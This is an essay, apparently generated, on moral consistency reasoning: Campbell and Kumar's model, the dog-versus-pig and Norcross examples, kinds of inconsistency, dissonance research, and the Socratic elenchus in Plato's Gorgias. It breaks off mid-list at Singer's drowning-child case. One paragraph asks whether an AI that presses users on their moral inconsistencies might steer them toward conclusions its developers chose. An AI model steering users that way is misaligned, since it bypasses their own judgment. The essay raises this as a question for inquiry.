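# Moral consistency reasoning: how exposing inconsistencies changes moral convictions, and whether an AI should press them

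## What is an inconsistency between moral judgments?

In moral consistency reasoning, a person notices that they have responded in opposing ways to two cases they see as alike in morally relevant respects, and resolves the conflict. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar named it, but the practice of drawing contradictions out of someone's moral opinions goes back at least to Socrates. It is one of the most common ways of arguing about right and wrong. Parents and children use it on each other, usually in some form of "but you said it was fine when she did it".

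A person thinks it is wrong to make dogs suffer for the taste of their meat, but buys pork from factory farms and sees nothing wrong with that. When a friend asks how dogs and pigs differ, the person can think of no difference that matters morally. This combination of views is not unusual. *Review of Animal Liberation Now* quotes, from Peter Singer's book, a Sentience Institute estimate that 98.3 percent of pigs in the United States live in factory farms, so an American who buys pork without asking where it came from is very probably buying factory-farmed pork.

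One can set out this person's commitments as four statements:

1. Making dogs suffer for the taste of their meat is wrong.
2. Making pigs suffer for the taste of their meat, as factory farms do on their customers' behalf, is not wrong.
3. The two cases do not differ in any morally relevant respect.
4. If two cases do not differ in any morally relevant respect, then either both are wrong or neither is.

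Statements 1, 3 and 4 together imply that making pigs suffer for the taste of their meat is wrong, which contradicts statement 2. Any three of the statements can be true together, but all four cannot, and logic alone doesn't determine which one to give up. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, similarly argues that people should either accept dog meat along with beef, chicken and pork or condemn all four. Most people are inconsistent because they accept the other three but condemn dog meat.

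Statement 3 matters most. A morally relevant difference is one that would justify judging the two cases differently. The fact that dogs bark and pigs do not is hardly morally relevant. In *Puppies, Pigs, and People* (2004), the philosopher Alastair Norcross imagines a man called Fred, who has lost the ability to enjoy chocolate and can restore it only with a hormone that puppies produce under prolonged torment. Fred keeps twenty-six puppies in cages in his basement, mutilates them and then butchers them. Nearly everyone condemns Fred, and Norcross asks what morally relevant difference there is between him and people who knowingly buy factory-farmed meat.

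Fred does the cutting himself, but he would be no better if he had hired someone to do it. Norcross argues that a single shopper can make a difference even to a huge industry, because the industry must respond to large numbers at some point. If it takes 10,000 people giving up chicken to spare 250,000 birds a year, each of them has a one in ten thousand chance of making the difference. The expected saving is then 25 birds a year, which is what he assumes one person eats. He admits that the threshold is a guess, but a higher one would raise the number of birds in proportion. It is doubtful that puppies are cleverer or more loyal than pigs, and Fred could have picked out stupid and disloyal puppies without improving his defence. The remaining difference is that people care more about puppies. Norcross considers this a psychological fact about the people who do the caring, and says it "can do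 no serious moral work", since it would excuse Fred if he lived among people who did not mind.

Someone might still hold that humans owe dogs something they do not owe pigs, because humans bred dogs as companions. Norcross's list does not quite cover that reply, and a person who sincerely accepts it rejects statement 3 and so is not inconsistent.

Statement 4, the rule of judging like cases alike, is much less controversial. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, a philosophical paper, calls one version of it Normative Universality: if one person ought to do something, then anyone else in relevantly similar circumstances ought to do it too. The paper treats this as close to a logical feature of words such as "ought" and "wrong", and compares it with a remark by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. This version changes the person acting, while the dog and pig example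 changes the victim, but both rest on the idea that a verdict should not change unless something relevant does.

### Formal and practical inconsistency

Statements 1 to 4 are formally inconsistent, which means they cannot all be true. Statements 1 and 2 alone are consistent because one is about dogs and the other is about pigs, just as "dogs bark" is consistent with "pigs do not bark". The contradiction arises only if the person also believes statements 3 and 4, and many people who love dogs and eat bacon have presumably never formed a belief about either statement. Yet something still seems wrong with how they respond to the two animals. Campbell and Kumar call this practical inconsistency.

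Norbert Paulo's *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (2019) defines practical inconsistency by imagining that two similar cases are really one. Someone's responses to the two cases are practically inconsistent if acting on one response would then rule out acting on the other. If the dog and the pig were a single animal, for example, horror at its treatment would move the person to refuse the meat, while being untroubled about eating it would move them to buy it, and they could not do both.

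This is why practical inconsistency can hold between feelings or motives as well as between beliefs. Formal inconsistency requires things that can be true or false, and horror is neither. But horror and appetite both move people to act, and the definition concerns only the actions the two responses would lead to. The definition fits less well when one of the responses is only a permission. If somebody thinks eating pork is acceptable but never wants any, the permission leads to no action that would conflict with the horror, and the four statements describe the problem better.

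In Campbell and Kumar's account, cases count as similar when the person judging them sees them as similar. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024), a critique of the account, quotes its requirement that the cases be alike "by one's own lights". A charge of inconsistency therefore differs from an ordinary moral disagreement. A vegetarian who thinks dogs and pigs are alike cannot charge a neighbour who sincerely thinks they differ with inconsistency, and must first argue about whether they do differ.

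Formal and practical inconsistencies often occur together, as Paulo observes, and one can usually turn a practical inconsistency into a formal one by spelling out the missing beliefs. But the reasons to care about them differ somewhat. If several beliefs are formally inconsistent, at least one of them is false, which is reason enough to re-examine them. Feelings cannot be false, so inconsistencies that involve them must matter for another reason. On Paulo's reading, Campbell and Kumar appeal to people's wish to think of themselves as having integrity, and to the needs of those around them. Someone whose moral reactions differ between similar cases is unpredictable, so others will hesitate to trust them. *Inconsistency in Ethics* (2020) accepts that consistency makes for clarity and responsibility, but argues that inconsistency is also a productive part of moral life and that philosophers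 often eliminate it too early.

### Three kinds of clash

In the dog and pig example, two judgments about particular cases conflict. Luptáková (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, calls this case-case inconsistency. It seems to be very common. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers regarded as morally equivalent. In the first round, participants answered 62 percent of the pairs inconsistently.

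Many of the inconsistencies behind that figure were probably modest, since participants answered on a six-point scale and the average gap between the two answers in a pair was about one point out of a possible five. The researchers also decided which cases were equivalent, so a participant who saw a relevant difference between two of them would count as inconsistent in the experiment but not by Campbell and Kumar's definition.

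A judgment about a case can also conflict with a general principle. Carl Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2017) gives the example of someone who considers the principle that lying is always wrong, yet judges that a particular lie would not be wrong. The pork buyer, who judges buying pork acceptable, faces the same kind of conflict if he or she also believes that nobody should cause severe suffering for a minor pleasure and knows what happens on factory farms. This conflict doesn't depend on any judgment about dogs.

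Luptáková uses the term case-principle inconsistency a little differently, for judgments that conflict with the principles health planners usually use to ration care. Those principles require giving priority to the more severely ill of two equally large groups of patients, but 44 percent of a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom did not always do so. A respondent who never accepted the principles has departed from official policy but has not contradicted any of their own beliefs.

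A person's beliefs can also conflict with their actions. Suppose that the pork buyer comes to think factory-farmed pork is wrong, tells friends so, and keeps buying it. The buyer's beliefs may now be consistent with one another, but the purchases conflict with them. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* calls such a pair normatively inconsistent, and its standard case is a preacher who condemns from the pulpit what he does in secret. On the paper's account, a person with this kind of inconsistency is a hypocrite only if they also display a vice, broadly that of presenting oneself as better than one is. Someone who buys bacon in a weak moment, or who has changed their mind since speaking against it last week, need not be a hypocrite.

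People also call double standards hypocrisy. In another of the paper's examples, two of a football fan's case judgments clash. He hopes that rioters in an African-American neighbourhood will be caught by the police and severely punished, but later excuses fans of his own team who burned cars, saying they were only blowing off steam. *Hypocrisy judgements are affected by target attitude strength* (Vaughan-Johnston, 2023) cites earlier research which found that people see some hypocrisy in a clash between two attitudes or two behaviours, but see the most in a clash between an attitude and a behaviour.

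### Intuitions, convictions and the discomfort of inconsistency

An intuition is a moral verdict that comes to mind without inference. For example, people are horrified by what Fred does to his puppies before they consider any argument. People often cannot defend their intuitions when asked for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) calls such people "dumbfounded", a word it takes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Philosophers who argue from cases still treat having an intuition as a reason to believe it is true, though further argument may defeat that reason.

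A conviction is a moral belief that a person holds firmly enough to act on and to keep in the face of casual challenge. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) describes moral convictions as attitudes that people see as resting on a fundamental distinction between right and wrong. People take them to be universally and objectively true, and authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on them. Strong feeling is not enough to make an attitude a moral conviction, since a person can support a football team passionately without thinking that everyone else should. A conviction does not have to begin as an intuition, because people can also reach one through argument.

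The political philosopher John Rawls often called the judgments from which moral inquiry starts "convictions", but he regarded them as only "provisional fixed points". In his method, reflective equilibrium, people revise their general principles, their judgments or both until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls admitted only considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed, calm and without a personal stake in the answer. The last condition might disqualify the pork buyer's verdict on pork. Paulo adds that judgments about cases must not conflict with each other, because otherwise people would not know which judgments the principles had to fit. Comparing cases addresses such conflicts directly, and people can do it without stating a principle.

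Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding clashing attitudes, or of acting against an attitude one holds. The social psychologist Leon Festinger introduced the idea in the 1950s and argued that people try to resolve the conflict, usually by changing an attitude. Inconsistency is a relation between responses, so a person can be inconsistent without feeling any dissonance, as the pork buyer may be for decades.

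The evidence for Festinger's theory is also weaker than its fame suggests. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated a standard type of experiment in 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 participants. Most of the students wrote an essay supporting a policy they were likely to oppose, typically a rise in tuition fees. Their attitudes shifted more than those of students who wrote on a neutral topic, but the shift was no larger among students who had a choice about writing the essay than among those who had none. The theory predicts a larger shift among those with a choice, because people without one can blame the instructions and have less of a conflict to resolve. Sleegers still thinks the overall shift supports the theory's core, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication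 Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Even so, it would be rash to assume that people who revise a moral judgment after comparing two cases do so to escape discomfort.

People must notice an inconsistency before it can bother them, and they notice other people's more readily than their own. Luptáková, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found this in two experiments with representative UK samples of 814 and 1,623 people, reported in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* The reason is unclear. Participants spent more time reviewing other people's answers than their own, but this explained only a fraction of the difference, and making participants accountable for their judgments had no effect. The result fits the idea that moral consistency reasoning works best when somebody else asks the questions.

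An AI system may now be the one raising a consistency challenge. It can do this with each of its users in private, by showing them two or more of their own moral commitments and asking how these fit together. The question is then whether the system respects its users' agency or steers them toward a conclusion that it or its developers chose, in a way that bypasses or narrows their own judgment.

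## What does Socratic refutation do to a person's beliefs?

Socrates challenged the consistency of his fellow Athenians' beliefs for decades, until they tried and executed him in 399 BC. He wrote nothing, and most evidence of his questioning comes from the dialogues of his follower Plato, which are literary works, not transcripts. In the early dialogues, Socrates usually questions someone who claims to be wise about a moral matter. He gets the person to agree to a few other points, then shows that these contradict the original claim. Scholars call this procedure the elenchus, from a Greek word for refutation or putting to the test.

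Most later scholars start from the analysis that the classicist Gregory Vlastos gave in his 1983 article "The Socratic Elenchus". *Socratic Philosophizing*, a survey of the debate, sets out his account. A person asserts a claim, p, which Socrates thinks is false. Socrates gets the person to agree to other claims, q and r, without arguing for them. He then shows that q and r together entail not-p, the person agrees, and Socrates declares p false. In the dialogue *Charmides*, for example, the young Charmides says that sound-mindedness is restraint. He agrees that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing and that restraint sometimes is not. Sound-mindedness therefore cannot be restraint, and the two drop the definition.

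Before the last step, Socrates has only exposed a formal inconsistency. In the last step he goes further and declares p false, and most of the scholarly dispute is about what could justify this.

### The refutation of Polus

The most famous Socratic refutation is in Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925). Polus, a young rhetorician, admires Archelaus, who became ruler of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old half-brother. Polus thinks Archelaus is happy because he got away with it. Socrates disagrees. He thinks Archelaus is wretched, and holds that doing wrong is worse for a person than suffering it. On this view, Archelaus harmed himself more than he harmed the half-brother he threw down a well.

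Polus replies that nobody in the world believes this. He describes the tortures that await a failed usurper, and he laughs. Socrates answers that he does not care about the number of witnesses on the other side and wants only one witness for his own, namely Polus. He then gets Polus to accept four statements:

1. Suffering wrong is worse than doing it.
2. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
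3. If one thing is more shameful than another, it is more painful, or worse, or both.
4. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.

Polus asserts both of the first two statements and sees no conflict, because he thinks being shameful is different from being bad for you. On their own the statements are consistent, as the two verdicts on dogs and pigs were. Statement 3 connects them, and Socrates has to argue for it. He asks why people call bodies, colours, sounds and customs fine, and suggests that it is always because they are useful or give pleasure. Polus agrees and praises the definition. Since the shameful is the opposite of the fine, it must involve pain or harm.

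Statements 2 and 3 imply that doing wrong is more painful than suffering it, or worse, or both. It is not more painful (statement 4), since wrongdoers plainly do not feel more pain than their victims. So it must be worse, which contradicts statement 1.

Socrates then asks whether anyone would choose what is both worse and more shameful. Polus answers that no one would, "by this argument at least". Socrates concludes that a wrongdoer ought to hurry to court to be punished, as a sick man hurries to a doctor. Polus calls this extraordinary, though he allows that it may agree with what they said earlier. He has lost the argument, but nothing in the dialogue suggests that he has begun to pity Archelaus.

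### The charge of ambiguity

Polus may have given in too soon. Vlastos argued in an earlier article (1967) that the refutation is a fallacy, and *Was Polus Refuted* (Pakaluk 2005) gives a compact version of the objection. Whatever is painful must be painful to somebody. When Socrates explains why people call a body fine, he mentions the delight of those who look at it. Statement 3 should therefore mean that shameful things are painful to observers, or else bad. But statement 4 is about the pain of the wrongdoer and the victim. Socrates never asks whether observers find doing wrong more painful to contemplate than suffering it. If they do, doing wrong could be more shameful without being any worse for the wrongdoer.

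In a comment on Pakaluk's post, D. Levy raises a similar difficulty about harm. People may call an action shameful because it threatens them or their community, but that doesn't mean it harms the person who did it. Socrates needs to show that Archelaus's actions harm Archelaus himself, not just Macedonia.

*challenge reiterated* (2005), a post on the same blog, reports that Vlastos called the argument "hollow", a victory over Polus but not over his view. *But the Refutation Wasn't Refuted* (2005), also on the blog, defends the argument. It holds that to judge something shameful is to be repelled by it, but that the pain of being repelled cannot be the reason for the judgment. On this view, the reason must be that the thing itself is either painful or bad. This account of shame is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the passage where Socrates explains beauty by the pleasure it gives the beholder.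 *The Refutation of Polus in Plato's Gorgias Revisited* (2016) takes a middle position, treating the argument as incomplete because Socrates justifies a main premise only later in the dialogue.

Callicles, an ambitious young Athenian who has been listening, makes a different charge of ambiguity, about the word "shameful". He distinguishes what is shameful by convention from what is shameful by nature. He says the weak majority make the conventions, and they call it shameful to take more than one's share because they are afraid of stronger men. By nature, he says, the worse thing is always more shameful, so suffering wrong is more shameful than doing it. Roberts, in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias*, shows that if Polus meant "shameful by convention" in statement 2 and Socrates meant "shameful by nature" in statement 3, nothing follows from the two statements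 together.

Polus probably did not mean this. Roberts agrees with the scholar James Doyle that Callicles reads too much into Polus's answer, since nobody mentions the distinction before Callicles does. Vlastos's objection is more damaging because it requires no theory about nature and convention.

Even a repaired argument would prove less than Socrates wants. As Pakaluk points out, it compares doing a wrong with suffering that same wrong, so it could show that murdering is worse than being murdered, but not that telling a small lie is worse than being murdered. Socrates needs the second claim too, because he says that doing wrong is the greatest of evils.

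### Why should Polus give up that belief?

Even if all the ambiguities were cleared up, Polus, like the pork buyer, could restore consistency by rejecting any one of his four statements. Socrates claims to have proved a thesis false when he has proved only that it conflicts with premises he never argued for, which Vlastos called "the problem of the elenchus." Socrates sometimes sees this himself. *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* (Potter, 1993) quotes a passage from the *Protagoras* in which Socrates asks Protagoras, a celebrated teacher, which of two conflicting statements they should renounce, then decides to reject the one Protagoras had proposed.

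Vlastos's solution was to credit Socrates with two assumptions. Assumption A is that anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation. Assumption B is that Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent. Together they imply that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true, because by A a false one would contradict other beliefs he holds, and by B his beliefs contain no such contradiction. Since Socrates accepts the premises he uses against Polus, those premises must be true and Polus's thesis must be false. If Polus tried to escape by rejecting a premise, then by A he would still have other beliefs that Socrates could use to refute him.

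Assumption A is very strong. Potter asks us to imagine someone with one false belief and a single true belief that contradicts it. When this person discovers the conflict, they cannot tell which belief is false and might discard the true one. Their remaining beliefs would be consistent, so there would be no inconsistency left to expose the error. Suppose that buying factory-farmed pork is wrong. The pork buyer could respond to the friend's question by ceasing to care about dogs, and if that was the only belief that conflicted with buying pork, nothing would be left to correct the mistake. For A to hold, everyone must have some true moral beliefs that they cannot get rid of, however hard they try to be consistent.

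Socrates' evidence for A was that he had always managed to find a contradiction in people who disagreed with him. But this shows only that their beliefs conflicted. To know that the beliefs they gave up were the false ones, he would already have had to know which moral beliefs are true. The philosopher Richard Kraut made this point in a reply to Vlastos, along with several others that *Socratic Philosophizing* reports. Socrates had a limited number of arguments, so he couldn't be sure of having a new one each time somebody rejected a premise. He also often said he was perplexed, which suggests that he did not think his own beliefs were consistent.

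Kraut doubted that there was a problem to solve, because every argument starts from premises it doesn't argue for, and a proof needs only true premises that seem compelling. In reply, Vlastos conceded that there was no evidence for A outside the *Gorgias*, and that in earlier dialogues Socrates simply chose premises so reasonable, and so firmly rooted in the other person's thinking, that nobody would abandon them to save the thesis. This account is more modest and probably better. It makes the outcome depend on a person's psychology, specifically on which beliefs they hold most firmly, and firmly held beliefs can be false.

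The *Gorgias* itself in a way tests A, because Callicles does what Polus could have done and rejects statement 2 in the sense that matters. Socrates warns Callicles that unless he can refute the conclusion, he will disagree with himself for the rest of his life. Socrates then looks for other beliefs to use against him, and gets him to abandon the view that all pleasures are good, which Callicles passes off as a joke. But as Roberts observes, Callicles never gives up his deeper conviction that the best life is one of large appetites and the power to satisfy them. Jenks writes in *The Sounds of Silence* that many commentators consider the refutation of Callicles obviously unsuccessful, but sets out to question that view.

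In *Plato's Philosopher*, the philosopher Donald Davidson accepts a version of Vlastos's assumption A, though he first warns that consistency alone is not much comfort. Some of our beliefs are almost certainly false, and making them consistent could remove knowledge as easily as error. His reasons for accepting the assumption come from his own theory of how people understand each other. To work out what others believe, we have to suppose that they are right about most things. If someone seemed wrong about nearly everything to do with dogs, we would have no grounds for saying that their beliefs were about dogs at all. A false belief therefore always comes with many related true ones, and is likely to conflict with some of them. Davidson concludes that people who make their beliefs consistent will be right in most large matters.

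Davidson's argument is a better reason than Socrates' record of winning arguments, but it supports less than Vlastos's Socrates needs. The true beliefs it guarantees could be mostly ordinary ones, such as that murder kills people and that torture hurts. Polus and Archelaus hold all of those, but the argument doesn't ensure that these beliefs entail an answer to whether a successful murderer is happy.

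### Refuting a claim to know

Hugh Benson avoids the problem by denying that Socrates is trying to prove anyone's thesis false. In *Socratic Method* (2009), he argues that an elenchus establishes only that the thesis and the premises are not all true. Socrates requires only that the person answering believe the premises, and that person believes the thesis too. Socrates therefore has no basis for treating the premises as more credible than the thesis, and cannot single out the thesis as false.

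Socrates can still conclude that the person lacks knowledge, because someone who knew what courage is would not contradict himself about it. On Benson's reading, the general Laches, who cannot give a consistent account of courage, has learned that he lacks this knowledge, but nothing yet about courage itself. The proper response to an elenchus would then be to hold one's view less confidently and keep looking, rather than adopt the opposite view.

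Benson also doubts that people come to Socrates with neat sets of contradictory propositions. Laches, for example, says that courage is endurance, but when questioned he prefers wise endurance. It is hard to say which he believed beforehand, because his opinions were vague and he held some more strongly than others. Such questioning may sometimes turn a vague belief into a definite one, and so partly create the inconsistency it exposes.

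The *Gorgias* is a problem for Benson's account. After refuting Polus, Socrates says that his own claim was true, and later asks whether he has not proved it. Roberts takes these statements at face value, and it is hard to see how else to take them. *Socratic Philosophizing* records many attempts to bring the dialogues under one account. But O'Connor, in *Does Socrates Have a Method*, reports that the twelve essays in a 2002 collection on the subject conclude that Socrates does not have a method. Perhaps he does different things with different people, testing a claim to knowledge with Laches but arguing with Polus for a conclusion he already holds.

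### The rule of sincerity

Socrates usually insists that people say what they think. When Protagoras offers to grant a point for the sake of argument, Socrates refuses, because he wants to test the two of them, not a hypothetical. He also tells Callicles not to answer with whatever comes into his head. Scholars call this the sincerity rule, or the "say what you believe" requirement.

Socrates requires people to say what they believe because he wants to change them, and a person who has granted a premise only for the sake of argument has no belief to revise when a contradiction appears. Logic does not require this rule. As Davidson notes, one can learn a great deal from finding an inconsistency in a set of statements that nobody believes. But Vlastos wrote that the elenchus had a double objective, to discover how everyone ought to live and to find out whether the person answering is living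 that way. Scolnicov, in *Socrates on the Unity of the Person*, adds that the rule stops people from hiding behind authority or majority opinion. Campbell and Kumar's condition that cases be alike by a person's own lights similarly ties the reasoning to what that person believes.

In the *Republic*, Socrates seems to break his rule that people must say what they believe. Thrasymachus, another professional teacher, declares that injustice is a virtue, then asks what difference it makes whether he believes it. Socrates says it makes none. Benson explains that Socrates is arguing against the claim about injustice, not using it as a premise. Socrates means to show that other things Thrasymachus accepts commit him to the opposite view, which will be a problem for Thrasymachus whether or not he was serious.

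Socrates also attributes beliefs to people that they don't think they hold. Before asking Polus anything about shame, he claims that Polus already believes doing wrong is worse than suffering it, which Polus flatly denies. According to Benson, Socrates counts whatever follows from a person's beliefs as one of their beliefs, even if they have never noticed it. In that sense everyone has infinitely many beliefs, most of which they would not recognise. But Socrates is careful not to use such a belief as a premise until he has led the person to it step by step.

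Socrates' rule that people must say what they believe is easy to evade. Late in the *Gorgias*, Callicles admits that he is answering only to end the conversation and to please his guest, the famous orator Gorgias. From then on, Socrates can complete his arguments, but he is no longer finding out what Callicles thinks.

### What happens to the people he questions

Benson counts 34 people who talk with Socrates in the dialogues he surveys, 21 of whom have some claim to wisdom that Socrates examines. None of them passes, and only seven come to accept that they are ignorant, one of them doubtfully. These people are Plato's characters, so the counts don't measure how often real people change their minds. But they do show that Plato, who admired the method, did not portray it as reliably persuasive.

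The seven include two young men (Charmides and Hippocrates), Socrates' old friend Crito, and a slave who gets a geometry problem wrong. None of the professional teachers among the 21 is included. Protagoras, Hippias, Gorgias, Polus and Thrasymachus all had reputations and, in most cases, fees to protect. Socrates continues the examination after the admission of ignorance only with the slave and his master, Meno.

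Euthyphro, a self-declared expert on religion, is prosecuting his father for murder and is sure that piety requires it. Socrates refutes each definition of piety he offers, until Euthyphro says he is in a hurry and leaves. At one point Euthyphro admits that he can't say what he means, which is different from admitting that he doesn't know what piety is.

Others became angry. In the *Apology*, Plato's version of the defence speech, Socrates says he examined politicians, poets and craftsmen to find out why an oracle had said nobody was wiser than he was. He exposed their ignorance, often in front of an audience, and young men began to imitate him for fun. Many of the people he refuted blamed him instead of revising their opinions, and he traces his prosecution to the resentment all this caused.

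Callicles does not stay angry for long, but near the end of the *Gorgias* he is still not quite persuaded. He tells Socrates that he somehow seems to be right, but that he himself feels as most people do. Socrates attributes this to Callicles' love of popular favour, and thinks he would be persuaded if they discussed the same questions often enough. The dialogue does not show those repeated discussions.

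In the *Symposium*, the politician Alcibiades describes how it feels to be refuted by Socrates. He says that Socrates is the only man who has ever made him ashamed. Socrates forces him to agree that he neglects his own deficiencies while he busies himself with the affairs of Athens. Alcibiades accepts this completely and can find no answer, but as soon as he leaves, he gives in to his desire for the crowd's applause and goes on living as before. He therefore runs away from Socrates as if from the Sirens, and sometimes wishes him dead.

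### Shame

In these conversations, a person can be ashamed of having been refuted or ashamed to give an honest answer.

Shame at being refuted seems to be part of how the elenchus is meant to work. Scolnicov calls a successful one a deep emotional transformation as well as a logical process, and notes that in Homer the related Greek word meant the shame of failing in word or deed. Admitting ignorance hurts, and people seldom do it willingly. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) suggests that the humiliation might drive someone to inquire further instead of remaining conceited. It may have done so for some people, but it apparently made Euthyphro leave. Even if shaming people this way works, it is a separate question whether it respects them.

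The other kind of shame casts doubt on the argument itself. Callicles thinks that Polus agreed to statement 2, that doing wrong is more shameful, only because he was embarrassed to deny it in company. Polus had similarly said that Gorgias, to avoid looking bad, claimed he would teach justice to any pupil who lacked it. If Callicles is right, Polus broke the sincerity rule without Socrates noticing or minding. The contradiction would then be between what Polus believed and what he felt able to say in public, and he could remove it by being more candid.

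Richard McKim, in an article on shame and truth in the *Gorgias*, reads the episode the opposite way, as showing that people's shame reveals what they believe underneath their clever opinions. On this view, Polus is ashamed to call injustice admirable because at some level he does think it bad for him. Callicles, who boasts of his frankness, gives this reading some support. When Socrates asks whether his praise of pleasure extends to the life of a male prostitute, Callicles protests that Socrates should be ashamed to mention it, so he evidently doesn't admire all pleasures.

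Both explanations are consistent with the blush. Asking Polus again in private, where he had nobody to impress, could help tell them apart. If he still said that doing wrong was more shameful than suffering it, his original answer was probably sincere. Plato never arranges such a conversation, and most of the dialogues take place before an audience, so it is hard to know how much of what people concede they actually believe.

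### Refutation as shared inquiry

Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, defends Socrates in *Open Socrates* (2025). She starts with questions she calls untimely, because people are already acting on an answer before they think to ask. Anyone raising a child or pursuing a career, for example, has in effect settled many questions about how to live. Such answers are very hard to examine alone because people rely on them all the time. Another person, who does not depend on the answer, can see what is wrong with it.

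Callard therefore regards refutation as something two people do together. Thinkers want to believe truths and avoid believing falsehoods, but it is hard for one person to do both at once. In a Socratic conversation, one person proposes an answer and the other looks for the mistake. The person whose answer fails loses nothing worth keeping. Socrates tells Gorgias that he would rather be refuted than refute someone else, because it is better to be freed from an evil than to free another person from it.

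Several scholars in *Socratic Philosophizing* hold related views. Harold Tarrant thinks Socrates exposes inconsistencies to help people pursue knowledge, and Wolfsdorf sees the search for definitions as largely cooperative. Socrates' conversation with Crito, who comes to the prison to urge him to escape, is also cooperative. They go through the principles they have long agreed on and find that escaping would violate them. Crito is reluctant, but he wants to know the answer as much as Socrates does.

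It suits the conversation with Polus less well. Socrates does let Polus ask the questions for a while, and says he would be grateful even to a child who could rid him of his foolishness. But he also tells Polus in advance what they will both turn out to believe, and he chooses every premise that leads there. *The Strangeness of Socrates*, in the London Review of Books, says such questioning is constructive only if people start from fairly reasonable beliefs, answer honestly, and end up with more reasonable views than the ones they gave up. Polus may not be answering honestly, and a person being led toward a conclusion that someone else has chosen is badly placed to judge whether it is more reasonable than what they believed before.

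Callard can reply that a person can be confident of a conclusion and still be willing to give it up. Late in the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that arguments of iron and adamant hold his conclusion in place. He immediately adds that he does not know how these things stand, only that nobody he has met could deny the conclusion without becoming ridiculous.

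## How do Campbell and Kumar explain a change of moral view?

Socrates got Polus to admit that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, but Polus never seemed to feel differently about the tyrant he admired. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar try to explain changes of view that go further, in which people also come to feel and act differently about a case. They set out their model in a 2012 paper, "Moral Reasoning on the Ground", and Campbell developed it in papers of 2014 and 2017. In the 2012 abstract, they call the model a unified empirical and philosophical account. Paulo explains that this means the model covers both how people resolve conflicts between their judgments about cases and how they should.

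### The fugitive and the son

Campbell and Kumar's main example comes from Norway during the German occupation. Paulo quotes the story as Campbell told it in 2014. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter whose mission had failed, fled the Nazis through the mountains and collapsed, snow-blind and nearly dead, at a Norwegian family's door. The family began to nurse him but soon realised how hard it would be to hide him and help him escape. If the Germans found out, they would kill the whole family. The mother felt sorry for Baalsrud and admired him, but she told the others, with great reluctance, that it would be "moral madness" not to hand him over.

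Her son Marius, who had become attached to Baalsrud, asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Baalsrud's position. She could have answered that the family should hand him over too. But when she and her family pictured it, the idea of sacrificing Marius repelled them. They began to see Baalsrud as a boy like Marius rather than a stranger, and they could find no morally relevant difference between the two cases. They now felt bound to do all they could to save Baalsrud, despite the danger.

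Marius asked his mother a question about another case, without telling her anything new about the risks or stating a principle about what families owe to fugitives. In Campbell and Kumar's terms, the imagined family in Oslo is the base case, because she is surer of her response to it, and Baalsrud is the target case, because the comparison challenges her verdict on him.

The question was well chosen because the mother's reason for surrendering Baalsrud, the danger to her own family, applied equally to the family in Oslo. If that danger justified surrendering him, it would also justify the Oslo family in handing over her son. She therefore could not appeal to the difference that must have mattered most to her, which was that the children endangered by sheltering Baalsrud were her own.

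Paulo writes out her thinking as four formally inconsistent beliefs, as with the dogs and the pigs, but he finds it more natural to call the inconsistency practical. Her feelings moved her to give up one fugitive and protect the other, and she could not have done both if the two had been the same young man. The practical description fits what happened next, since her feelings about Baalsrud changed along with her opinion.

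### Two systems

The model relies on the common idea in psychology that people have two systems for processing information. System 1 is usually fast, automatic and emotional, and people cannot observe how it works. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and on Campbell and Kumar's account it involves no significant emotion or motivation. For example, horror at Fred's basement full of puppies comes from System 1, while working out how many chickens one shopper can save takes System 2.

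Some psychologists draw much bolder conclusions from the two systems. *Moral Reasoning and Emotion* (May and Kumar, 2018) describes Joshua Greene's studies of dilemmas about runaway trains. Most people think it acceptable to divert a train from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but not to push a man in front of the train to stop it. Brain scans show more activity in areas associated with calculation when people consider diverting the train, and in areas associated with emotion when they consider pushing the man. Greene concludes that controlled thinking generally leads people to favour the greater good, while automatic responses lead them to reject harming people up close. Other researchers dispute his reading of the dilemmas.

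Campbell and Kumar call their version of the dual-process model "minimalist". According to Paulo, it leaves open whether System 2 has to follow rules, whether either system supports a particular moral theory, and whether one is more reliable than the other. It assumes only that both systems guide moral judgment and can influence each other.

Some evidence suggests that deliberate thought can change emotional responses. May and Kumar cite research showing that people who give up meat for moral reasons tend to become disgusted by eating it. These vegetarians do not seem to have been unusually prone to disgust beforehand, which suggests that the moral belief came first. Americans similarly became more disgusted by smoking after they learned how harmful it was and began to condemn it. Neither finding comes from an experiment that assigned people to hold a moral belief, so the order of events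 is partly an inference.

Kumar also argues, in a 2016 paper listed on PhilPeople, that a moral judgment is a combination of a belief and an emotion. On that view, people who accept a conclusion without feeling differently have only partly changed their minds. Callicles, who half agreed with Socrates but felt no differently, fits that description rather well.

### From the pond to the famine

The philosopher Peter Singer published the best-known example of this kind of reasoning in 1972. A person walking past a shallow pond sees a small child drowning and can save the child at the cost of a new suit. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to walk on. But many of the same people think it acceptable to spend their spare money on luxuries when it could feed a starving child in a distant country. Paulo uses this example to set out Campbell and Kumar's model in five steps:

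1. The person responds quickly to both cases. Leaving the child in the pond seems wrong, and keeping the money seems acceptable.
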